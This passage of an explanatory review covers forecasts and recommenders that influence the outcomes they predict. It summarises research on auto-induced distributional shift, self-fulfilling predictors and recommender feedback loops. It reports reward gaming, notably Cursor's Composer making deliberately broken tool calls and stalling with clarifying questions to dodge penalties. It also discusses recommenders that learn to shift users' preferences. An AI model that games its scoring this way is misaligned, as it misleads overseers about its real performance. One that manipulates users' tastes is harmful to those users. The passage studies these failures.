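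Hudson also tried to retrain a model that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring the model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as removing the influence of forecasts on decisions from the training signal. Comparing two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced manipulation faster and further than removing that influence. Hudson suspects the differences helped because the more accurate forecaster gained if the decision-maker chose the action it could predict better.

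The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A forecaster that knows more than the others about a particular action can gain by steering the decision towards that action, even if it is a bad one. Hudson names unequal information as a problem for future work.

The method also gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. A decision-maker can strengthen that incentive by always choosing an action on which the forecasters disagree, but then even a little noise in the forecasts makes the choice random. Choosing at random among acceptable actions is more robust. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what they order there. Finally, the forecasters must have no other way to affect the outcome. A forecaster that could secretly cause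 a surprise would beat its rivals by predicting it, as in the Predict-O-Matic's market for entropy.

### Scoring the error without the randomness

Boeken and colleagues propose another solution, which needs only one forecaster. The Brier loss rewards the concert forecaster for making the event less random, so they remove that part and score only an estimate of the squared error $(p-f)^2$. If $n$ similar events get the same forecast $p$ and a fraction $\hat{p}$ of them happen, the estimate is

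$$(\hat{p}-p)^2-\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

If 80 of 100 concerts sell out after a forecast of 1.0, the estimated error is 0.038. The self-consistent forecast of 0.6 has an expected error of zero, so it now scores better than the forecast of 1.0.

The estimate needs at least two comparable events for each action, which makes it hard to use for a single event such as a presidential election. It also removes the reward for certainty without adding a reward for good outcomes. All three accurate forecasts of the bank run would get the same perfect score, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that leaves the bank fairly safe.

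## How training can teach a system to exploit its own influence

Plain retraining moved the concert forecast to 0.6, although 1.0 would have scored better. Other training methods can reach such higher-scoring forecasts with the same scoring rule. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built several small environments to test which methods do this.

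### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. If a program trained on summer data to predict car crashes is then used in snow, its data have shifted, but the program did not cause the shift. If its warnings prevent crashes, it has caused a shift, in this case a beneficial one. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) points out that deployed models usually face both kinds of change at once. For example, a news site's logs may show that readers are losing interest in football, but not whether the recommender or the end of the season caused it.

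Suppose the site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, and some readers are much harder to predict than others. Driving those readers away would raise the score, so an incentive to do so is *present*. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it does drive those readers away.

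Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, they keep test data out of training so that a model can't raise its test score by memorising the answers. A model can also fail to pursue an incentive that its training reveals, for instance because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away. A recommender that does not influence its readers may therefore start to do so with more training. Krueger and colleagues addressed this by making their test environments so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive that its training revealed.

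### A bad forecast that makes the next target easier

In their prediction test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at every step and is penalized by the squared error of each forecast. Both numbers average zero, so the best immediate forecast for each is 0. But whenever the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step.

If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts 0 for both has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25, all of it from that number.

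Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by staying near 0. It adjusts each forecast to reduce the current error and treats the numbers as fixed, so it never rewards a forecast for making the next step easier.

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method for tuning settings such as how fast a model learns. It trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%, then slightly alters every learner's settings. If one learner's forecast happens to rise above 0.5, its next target is easier, its score improves, and the method copies it. With large populations, many learners ended up making the bad forecast, even though the loss function had not changed.

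### Playing against one's past self

Another test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous move. Its rewards were:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always scores 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers wanted a *myopic learner*, one that optimises only its immediate score, so they counted cooperating as failure. Such a learner has no reason to change its future data, because the benefit would come too late to count.

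The plain learning algorithm defected, as intended, but large populations often cooperated when the interval between copying steps was short. They did so even when the interval was a single round, which seems too short for any future benefit to count. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, and is collecting the reward for it.

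Suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. Two rounds after the switch, both defectors are playing against their own earlier defections and earning −0.5. The other three still earn 0, so the method starts replacing the defectors with cooperators.

To separate this effect from looking ahead, the researchers tried a different outer loop that adjusted the agents to maximise their total reward over an interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

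They also tested Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. They set it to ignore future rewards and used no outer loop. In 3 of the 5 runs they show in detail, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time.

The agent cannot see its previous move, so it confuses the effect of that move with the effect of its current one. When it has been cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, and its estimate of the value of defecting rises until it switches. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 each time, the estimate falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating. Like the instructor who thought her criticism worked, the agent credits an action with results that depend on which moves its own policy made beforehand.

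The Q-learning result is more fragile than "3 of 5" suggests. Over 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated after the researchers gave them a cooperative starting state and an invented memory of being punished for defecting. Without that kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. Still, the cooperation lasted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, so a learner set to ignore the future can still behave as if it takes the future into account.

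### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, raising a competitor's score instead of its own.

In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with plain training. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when a population of only 10 went through selection after every round. With Q-learning, no agent cooperated most of the time.

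### The simulated news recommender

The same paper describes a simulated news service with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. The reader's type then becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much it liked the top article. Its interest in that article's topic always goes up.

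Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, training 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based selection for accuracy. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience.

More accurate recommenders might change readers more regardless of how they were trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with selection changed readers more than those trained without it only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less when it was lower. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

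Readers in this simulation change because the researchers wrote rules for it, so even a recommender that picked articles at random would raise interest in whatever it showed. The experiment therefore measures how much a training method adds to this built-in effect, and cannot show how strongly real readers respond. The pattern also appeared only when the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

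In the news service simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change under population-based training, and it made learning harder when population-based training was not used. As the copies of the news service drifted apart, the best recommendation in one was no longer the best in another, so a learner that kept moving between copies had to keep readjusting. This problem did not arise in the tests where swapping worked, because the best immediate action was the same in every copy. Real groups of users differ from one another at least as much as the simulated ones did.

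### The argument over pure predictors

Whether training can teach a purely predictive system to exploit its influence depends partly on where the training data come from. When a language model learns to guess the next word of a text that someone wrote years ago, the word is already fixed, so influencing the world could not improve the guess. The model may later forecast real events, and people may act on those forecasts, but its training never rewarded it for influencing them.

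Gradient descent offers some protection even when forecasts affect outcomes. It calculates how a small change to the model would alter the error, but it normally traces only the steps inside the program, so it leaves out the effect a forecast has on the error by changing a reader's behaviour. Trial and error keeps any change that lowers the error, however it does so, which is why population-based training could find ways to exploit influence that plain training missed.

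In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) argues that a predictor would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its model of the world might include a machine that issues forecasts without identifying that machine as itself. He contrasts the predictor with a stock analyst who expects a company's shares to stay overvalued for another month. The analyst realises that publishing this forecast would make investors sell, so he looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. Maxwell thinks somebody would have to build that search into a predictor as an extra function.

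He offered 100 dollars for a good counterexample, and several readers replied. Evan Hubinger argued that training favours simple models, and that if a predictor's data force it to model itself, the simplest arrangement is to use the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the forecaster. Maxwell answered that a predictor could do this without recognising that it is the forecaster it represents.

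Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on Maxwell's post, thought the answer depended on the training set-up. He agreed with Maxwell about predictors trained on a fixed dataset. But if a predictor issues forecasts and is scored later on what happens, training will favour versions that find forecasts which come true. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he meant. Finnveden replied that developers could set up such training while thinking they were doing ordinary supervised learning. The two positions are compatible, and what matters in practice is which kind of training a given system gets.

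In Vanessa Kosoy's example, a predictor pushes the world towards one outcome just by fitting its data, without needing self-awareness or an incentive. The predictor names one of two outcomes, A or B, at random according to its own probabilities. If it names A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it names B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that it has no influence and estimates how often each outcome occurs. If its probability for A starts at 50% and it refits to each large new batch of outcomes, that probability drops to about 18% after 100 batches and keeps falling towards zero.

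Maxwell announced in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* that the prize went to a commenter called Bunthut. Bunthut imagined a predictor with a crude belief about "the metal box on the desk", which is the predictor itself. It believes that the box always issues whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Suppose somebody asks how likely their digital records are to last a century. A low estimate would make them neglect the records and buy paper, which would call for more paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest estimate that would come true, and gives that estimate. The forecast is accurate, so nothing in the data corrects the belief. The example is far-fetched, but it has the same structure as the tribe's dawn ritual.

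#### Routes that nobody designs

Hudson asks how the incentive could take hold if developers never deliberately train a model through its effect on outcomes, and lists four routes:

- The model might search among possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or because training produced such a search.
- Something other than gradient descent might select among models, such as population-based training or competition between companies.
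- A model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unintended way once its forecasts have influence.
- Developers might build powerful models by a process that does not rely on gradients.

Krueger and colleagues' experiments with populations provide small-scale evidence for the selection route. Hudson's experiments, which deliberately trained a model through its influence on decisions, suggest how the problem could grow once it has started. The worse the model's forecast for an action, the more it gained by steering the decision away from that action, which weakened the pressure to improve the forecast.

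#### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out training rules meant to prevent this. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training must not reward or select it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers also must not choose between saved versions of the model by measuring their errors after release, since that would favour versions that had made the world easier to predict.

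The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several answers would each come true if given, a separate program chooses among them using written criteria that people can inspect.

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound that probability by

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}},$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times as common, the bound is one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities should be small, on the grounds that serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training has no signal that favours them. It does not measure either one, and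 it specifies requirements for a system without training one.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal condition is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. The condition also applies to one training run at a time. Observations made after release may enter the next run's dataset, so over several releases the data would come to reflect earlier forecasts. Successive predictors could therefore settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, as happened with retraining in the concert example.

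### When a deployed system keeps learning

Much recent work aims to connect training more closely to what happens after release. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a person's next message as a training signal, by comparing what the model wrote with what it would have written if it had seen that message first. Its training conversations came from an existing collection, so the model in training could not affect them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also used fixed data, but calls for deployed models to keep updating from their own conversations. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the improved model goes back into use to collect data for its next round of training.

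The software company Cursor already runs such a loop on its customers. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type, and collect the next batch of data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A model trained this way can learn when not to make a suggestion, which was welcome here but also changes the data the model will be scored on.

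*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unwelcome result of training Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. At first, it discarded any training example in which Composer had incorrectly called a tool, such as a function for reading files. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. This is auto-induced distributional shift in a commercial product, because the model raised its score by changing which of its actions reached the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

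Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced how often it made edits, but the company noticed and changed the reward.

In both cases, Composer exploited the way Cursor collected and scored its data and did not change what programmers wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice. That is a good reason to expect complaints about broken tool calls, but it is less reassuring about a system that lowers its users' expectations, because those users would also complain less.

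Live testing can also recreate the outer loop from the population experiments. Cursor compares versions of Composer by giving them to different users. In one test, users of a new version sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If each user stayed with one version for months, a version that made its users easier to please would look better and be more likely to be kept. Randomly reassigning users every day would spread that benefit across all the versions, much as context swapping did. Reassignment would not help if every version changed users in the same direction, because comparing the versions would show no difference.

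## Recommender systems and the narrowing of what people choose

People scrolling through a video feed never see the videos that the recommender left out, so they are less likely to notice its mistakes than a programmer is to notice a coding assistant's broken tool calls. The company also collects no data on how they would have reacted to those videos. A mistake about their tastes can therefore last a long time without anyone complaining.

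### The feedback loop

A recommender shows a person some items, and the person chooses among them. The company retrains the model on those choices, and the retrained model determines what the person sees next.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the recommender system at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone swipes for more, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It predicts how long the person would watch each one and whether they would like or share it, then combines these predictions into a score using weights that reflect the company's business goals. It sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. The user's reactions to these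 videos feed into later updates of the model, but the billions of videos the user isn't sent produce no data about them.

Suppose Ana likes folk and jazz equally, and plays half of the songs a music app shows her in each genre. In the first week the app happens to show her 60 folk songs and 40 jazz songs, so she plays 30 and 20. A model trained only on plays will predict that she prefers folk. If the app fills next week's 100 slots in proportion to her plays, the split stays at 60 to 40 indefinitely. If it favours the leading genre more strongly, for example by filling the slots in proportion to the square of her plays, folk's share rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over the next three weeks, even though her tastes have not changed.

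The error comes from a misspecified model, not from a failure to revise, since the app updates its model every week. The model treats plays as a direct sign of taste and doesn't account for the effect of the app's own recommendations. If the app also recorded which songs it had shown her, it could divide plays by showings and find that she plays half the songs it shows her in each genre. It would have to do this early, because an estimate based on four jazz songs a week is very noisy.

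### Narrower, more alike, or changed

People use "narrowing" for several outcomes that need separate measurements: a person's range of choices may shrink, people's choices may become more alike (*homogenisation*), or what people want may change (a preference shift).

The table shows how many songs three people play in a week, first without a recommender and then with each of two recommenders. It measures the overlap between two people's genres with the *Jaccard index*, the number of genres both people play divided by the number at least one of them plays.

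| | No recommender | Same mix for everyone | One genre each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 3 folk, 3 jazz | 2 folk, 2 jazz, 2 pop | 6 folk |
| **Ben** | 3 jazz, 3 pop | 2 folk, 2 jazz, 2 pop | 6 jazz |
| **Cara** | 3 pop, 3 folk | 2 folk, 2 jazz, 2 pop | 6 pop |
| **Genres per person** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Overlap of any two people** | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

When everyone gets the same mix, each person listens more widely, but they all listen to the same things. When each person gets only one genre, everyone's range halves and their listening no longer overlaps. A company that tracked only each genre's total plays would miss both changes, because each genre gets 6 of the 18 plays in every column.

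The table also doesn't show whether anybody's preferences changed. If Ana plays six folk songs, she may have stopped liking jazz, or the app may have stopped offering it. To find out, a researcher would have to offer her both genres with equal prominence and compare her choices with those she made before she used the app.

### Simulating the loop

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) was among the first papers to simulate the whole feedback loop between a recommender and its users. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items became available at every step. Each user consumed one item per step, never the same one twice, and chose it based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high the recommender ranked it. Rank mattered so much that a user would pick the tenth-ranked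 item over the top one only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much.

Some overlap between users is desirable, since two people who love folk should often hear the same songs. The researchers therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one based on everyone's true tastes. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the recommender, and measured how much more the pairs overlapped than they would have with ideal recommendations.

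Training the recommender only once made the paired users' choices slightly too alike for a while, but the overlap then returned to the ideal level. Retraining it at every step made the excess overlap keep growing without making users any better off. This happened with every method except random recommendations. Ranking by popularity made randomly paired users most alike, and matching items to users by their attributes had the smallest effect. Users whose choices became most like other people's tended to benefit least from the recommendations, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose most.

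In this simulation, revising the model more often made the problem worse, because each revision used data that earlier recommendations had shaped. The comparison is imperfect because the recommender that trained once had 50 steps of data from before recommendations began, while the one that kept retraining had only 10. Still, in a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for this influence made repeatedly trained recommenders more useful and reduced homogenisation.

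#### The diversity paradox

Some later studies found that recommenders widen each person's range while total consumption becomes concentrated on fewer items, a pattern researchers call the *diversity paradox*. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues re-examined it in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), using simulations that start from real records. One set covers 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, such as coffee and electrical outlets, and the other covers 366 users of the music service Last.fm and 9,254 artists.

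The simulated users shopped or listened for two years, making as many choices each day as the real users had. The *adoption rate*, which the researchers set at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%, was the probability that a user made a given choice from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, users chose for themselves from a set in which 40% of the items were generally popular, 40% were their own past favourites and 20% were new to them. The researchers tested eight recommendation methods, retrained each one monthly and ran every simulation five times.

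They measured diversity with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over the items and approaches 1 when one item gets nearly all of it. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who had followed more recommendations spread their listening much more evenly over their artists, but the same effect was weak for Amazon customers. Total purchases on Amazon generally became more concentrated as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF method, the Gini coefficient of total purchases was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Raising adoption from 20% to 80% with this method increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

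Homogenisation also depended on the method and the market. Under three of the eight methods, the overlap between Amazon customers more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption. On Last.fm it rose by at most about 15%. With ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, it fell slightly.

Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each simulation over time instead of comparing the final results. Individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate in both datasets. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory, because the loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

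That conclusion is too strong, because the tested adoption rates include 0, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't be the only cause of the decline. The simulated users' habit of returning to past favourites could produce the decline without any recommender. If people who follow recommendations end up with more varied habits than people who don't, that is a real difference, even if both groups' habits become less varied over time.

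The individual Gini coefficient covers only items that a person has already consumed, so it measures how evenly they divide their attention, not how many things they try. A listener who has played two artists ten times each scores 0. If she tries a third artist once, her score rises to 0.29, which counts as a loss of diversity. Longer records can also raise the score even when habits stay the same. Someone who plays one artist twice as often as another might have played each of them once after two songs, for a score of 0. After 30 songs the counts are 20 and 10, and the score is 0.17. If the counts accumulate from month to month, as the paper's definition implies, part of the decline in diversity may just reflect longer histories.

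### How repeated recommendations could change tastes

Chaney and colleagues kept their users' tastes fixed. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, an item's appeal depended partly on its popularity, so recommendations could change its appeal indirectly by making it more popular. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) study a model in which each recommendation changes a person's taste directly. They represent the person's taste at time $t$ by a list of numbers $p_t$, one for each feature an item might have, such as comedy or politics, and the recommended item by a similar list $q_t$. Both lists, treated as arrows, have length 1. The person's *affinity* for the item is the inner product $p_t^\top q_t$, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for the strongest dislike.

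After each recommendation, the taste moves by

$$\tilde p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t,$$

and the model then rescales the result to length 1. The number $\eta$ sets how impressionable the person is. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and the stronger their reaction, the further they move.

If the recommender shows the same item $q$ every time and $\eta$ stays constant, the affinity after $t$ recommendations follows from

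$$\frac{1}{(p_t^\top q)^2}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{(p_0^\top q)^2}-1\right).$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and a starting affinity of 0.5, the affinity reaches 0.83 after 10 recommendations and 0.97 after 20. Starting from 0.2, it reaches 0.96 after 30. An initial dislike of −0.5 deepens to −0.97 after 20.

In this model, a recommender can therefore get a nearly perfect score with almost no information about its users. It only has to find one item that a person likes slightly and keep showing it. The person's tastes shift to match the unchanging recommendation, even though the recommender isn't designed to change anyone.

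Dean and Morgenstern use the term *mode collapse* for what happens to a population when a recommender gives each person their closest match. If there are many users and few items, people whose tastes start close to the same item end up with the same taste, while groups around different items stay apart.

#### Recommendations that leave tastes alone

A recommender that always shows people what they already like best can still change their tastes. Suppose a person's taste points halfway between two items, at an angle of 30 degrees to each, so their affinity for both is 0.87. The recommender picks one, and the person's taste shifts slightly towards it. That item now has the higher affinity, so the recommender keeps showing it until the person's taste has turned the full 30 degrees. Even a myopic learner would do this, because it chooses the item with the best immediate score at every step.

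Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing at random between items whose pulls cancel out. In this example, showing each item half the time keeps the taste close to where it started. They prove that a suitable mix achieves this with high probability if people become less impressionable over time and the available items are varied enough. If people stay equally impressionable, their tastes keep fluctuating.

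This lowers the recommender's score. The person's affinity for what they see stays around 0.87, whereas repeating one item would have raised it to 1. An objective that rewards long-run affinity creates a control incentive to let the person's taste shift. The method also requires an estimate of the person's original taste, but the recommendations used to get that estimate will already have started to change the taste.

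The model does not show whether real tastes change this way, or how quickly. It assumes that people grow fonder of whatever they like, but Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom has the opposite effect. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news readers had the same limitation.

### What people watch, hear and buy on real platforms

Real platforms do not always narrow people's choices. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a 60-day experiment from early 2025 on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the test.

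The improvements made people's viewing slightly more varied. Each person played 1.2% more distinct titles, while their total plays rose by only 0.62%. Across all subscribers, plays moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, which measures concentration as the sum of the squares of each title's share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

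Aridor and colleagues argue that a recommender suggests hits when it has too little evidence of what someone likes. Better algorithms extract more from the same data, so they can more reliably recommend less famous titles. On this account, a recommender may narrow people's choices because its model is too crude, and improving the model can widen them again. Viewing time also rose, by 0.37%, so Netflix got the extra variety without losing engagement.

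All the researchers worked for Netflix. Both groups had a recommender, so the experiment compared a newer version with an older one and can't show how people would choose without recommendations. It also didn't measure whether individual subscribers became more alike or whether their tastes changed.

Whether a recommender appears to increase or reduce diversity depends heavily on what it is compared with. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate the effects of other recommenders. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16% and hardly increase the overall diversity of viewing. Netflix's current system leads to much more diverse viewing than either a popularity ranking or *matrix factorisation*, the method Netflix used ten years earlier. Matrix factorisation infers tastes from patterns in many people's choices. A company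 that compared its recommender with a list of the most popular titles could therefore truthfully report that the recommender increases diversity.

Field experiments have found both patterns in the table. Aridor and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on Spotify, by David Holtz and co-authors, as evidence that personalisation spreads total consumption over more products. Barlacchi and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that recommendations reduce the diversity of listening. Both can be true if each listener settles into a narrower niche and the niches differ, as in the column with one genre each. For shopping, Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar as an example of the diversity paradox, in which individuals explore more while total demand becomes more concentrated, which is closer to the column in which everyone gets the same mix.

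### Whether recommendations change opinions

It is much easier to change what people watch than what they think. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Balanced lists had two videos from each side of the debate, while slanted lists had three from the side of the video just watched and one from the other. Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average.

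The slanted lists changed what people chose. Liberals picked liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did from balanced lists, and conservatives picked conservative ones 12 points more often. Clicking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so these shifts need not mean that anyone's taste in videos had changed. Participants also preferred videos from their own side, choosing more of them from both kinds of list than they would have by clicking at random.

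Their opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. Nearly all the estimated effects of the slanted lists were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives shifted by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. The opening video itself had a small effect on moderates who then received slanted lists, so the survey could detect persuasion.

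The fourth experiment tested the popular idea of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's real recommendations after an extreme video tended to be slightly more moderate.

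These experiments tested only part of the loop. The lists were not personalised, and nobody retrained a model on the participants' choices. A 23-minute session can't rule out effects that build up over months or are limited to a small group of susceptible people. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

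#### Seven weeks on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on a working platform, which did find a change in opinions. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. Working without X's involvement, the researchers paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for an average of seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

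About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to roughly the 55th. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party identification nor hostility towards the other party changed detectably.

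Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though this comparison involved about three times as many people. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation involves the accounts people follow. They compared the posts the two feeds would show the same user. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were 20% more common, liberal posts were 3% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, against 8.0% of those who did not. These follows would affect the chronological feed too, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was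 9 percentage points higher. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore still see many posts from accounts it had led them to follow.

This is one plausible reason why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had such different effects. Another is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change in Democrats' views, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

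The experiment shows that X's feed changed some people's opinions, but not that the algorithm gained from those changes or learned to cause them. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations, but they may just have found the posts more entertaining. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that promoted lively posts could shift people's politics as a side effect, even if their new opinions did not raise its score.

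These field experiments cannot show *user tampering*, in which a recommender learns to change its users because doing so raises its later score. Researchers would need to show that people with the new opinions were more profitable or easier to predict, and that training had favoured certain recommendations for that reason. One possible test, which none of the experiments ran, is to train two versions of a recommender that differ only in whether they receive credit for a user's behaviour in later weeks, and see whether the version with credit changes people more.

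### When the recommender changes too

Most deployed recommenders keep learning, so a lasting change in what people see may come from changes in the model, the users or both. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with automated accounts that first copied the viewing histories of real people. When accounts with a history of extremist videos switched to moderate ones, YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier history. In this experiment, the recommender adapted to the accounts' new behaviour instead of steering them back to extremist videos.

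The field experiment by Luo and colleagues involved real users. In spring 2022, the Chinese video platform asked 28 celebrities to record short messages telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For one week, between 1 and 5 in the morning, it added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen group of users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received at least one reminder, compared with 2% of the second.

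The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the week and total use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for weeks after the bonus ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Routine data could not correct this error in its model, much as the seller who always charged 10 never learned how many items she could sell at 2. The campaign made the recommender show videos it would not otherwise have shown. People watched them, the model updated, and later feeds contained more similar videos.

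The explanation fits the changes in people's feeds, but Luo and colleagues inferred the model's update from what it recommended afterwards. Some viewers may also have started seeking out the celebrities, as X's users did when they followed new accounts. And the effect is surprisingly large for a campaign that gave each person at most one boosted video.

If the explanation is right, the recommender corrected an error in its model of its users, as a well-designed learner should. But the company had built it to maximise engagement, so it used what it had learned to keep people watching at an hour when the campaign was telling them to go to bed.

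## Why reinforcement learning rewards changing people's preferences

The seven-week experiment on X showed that a feed can shift people's opinions, but it did not show that the shift helped the algorithm meet its objective. Reinforcement learning can reward such a shift because it credits an action with later rewards. A recommendation that gets few clicks today can still be reinforced if it makes the person more likely to click next month.

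### When pushing one topic pays

A designer can model preference change by treating a person's preferences as part of the state that the system's actions change. Each recommendation earns a reward that depends on the person's current preferences, and the recommendation may also change the preferences that determine later rewards.

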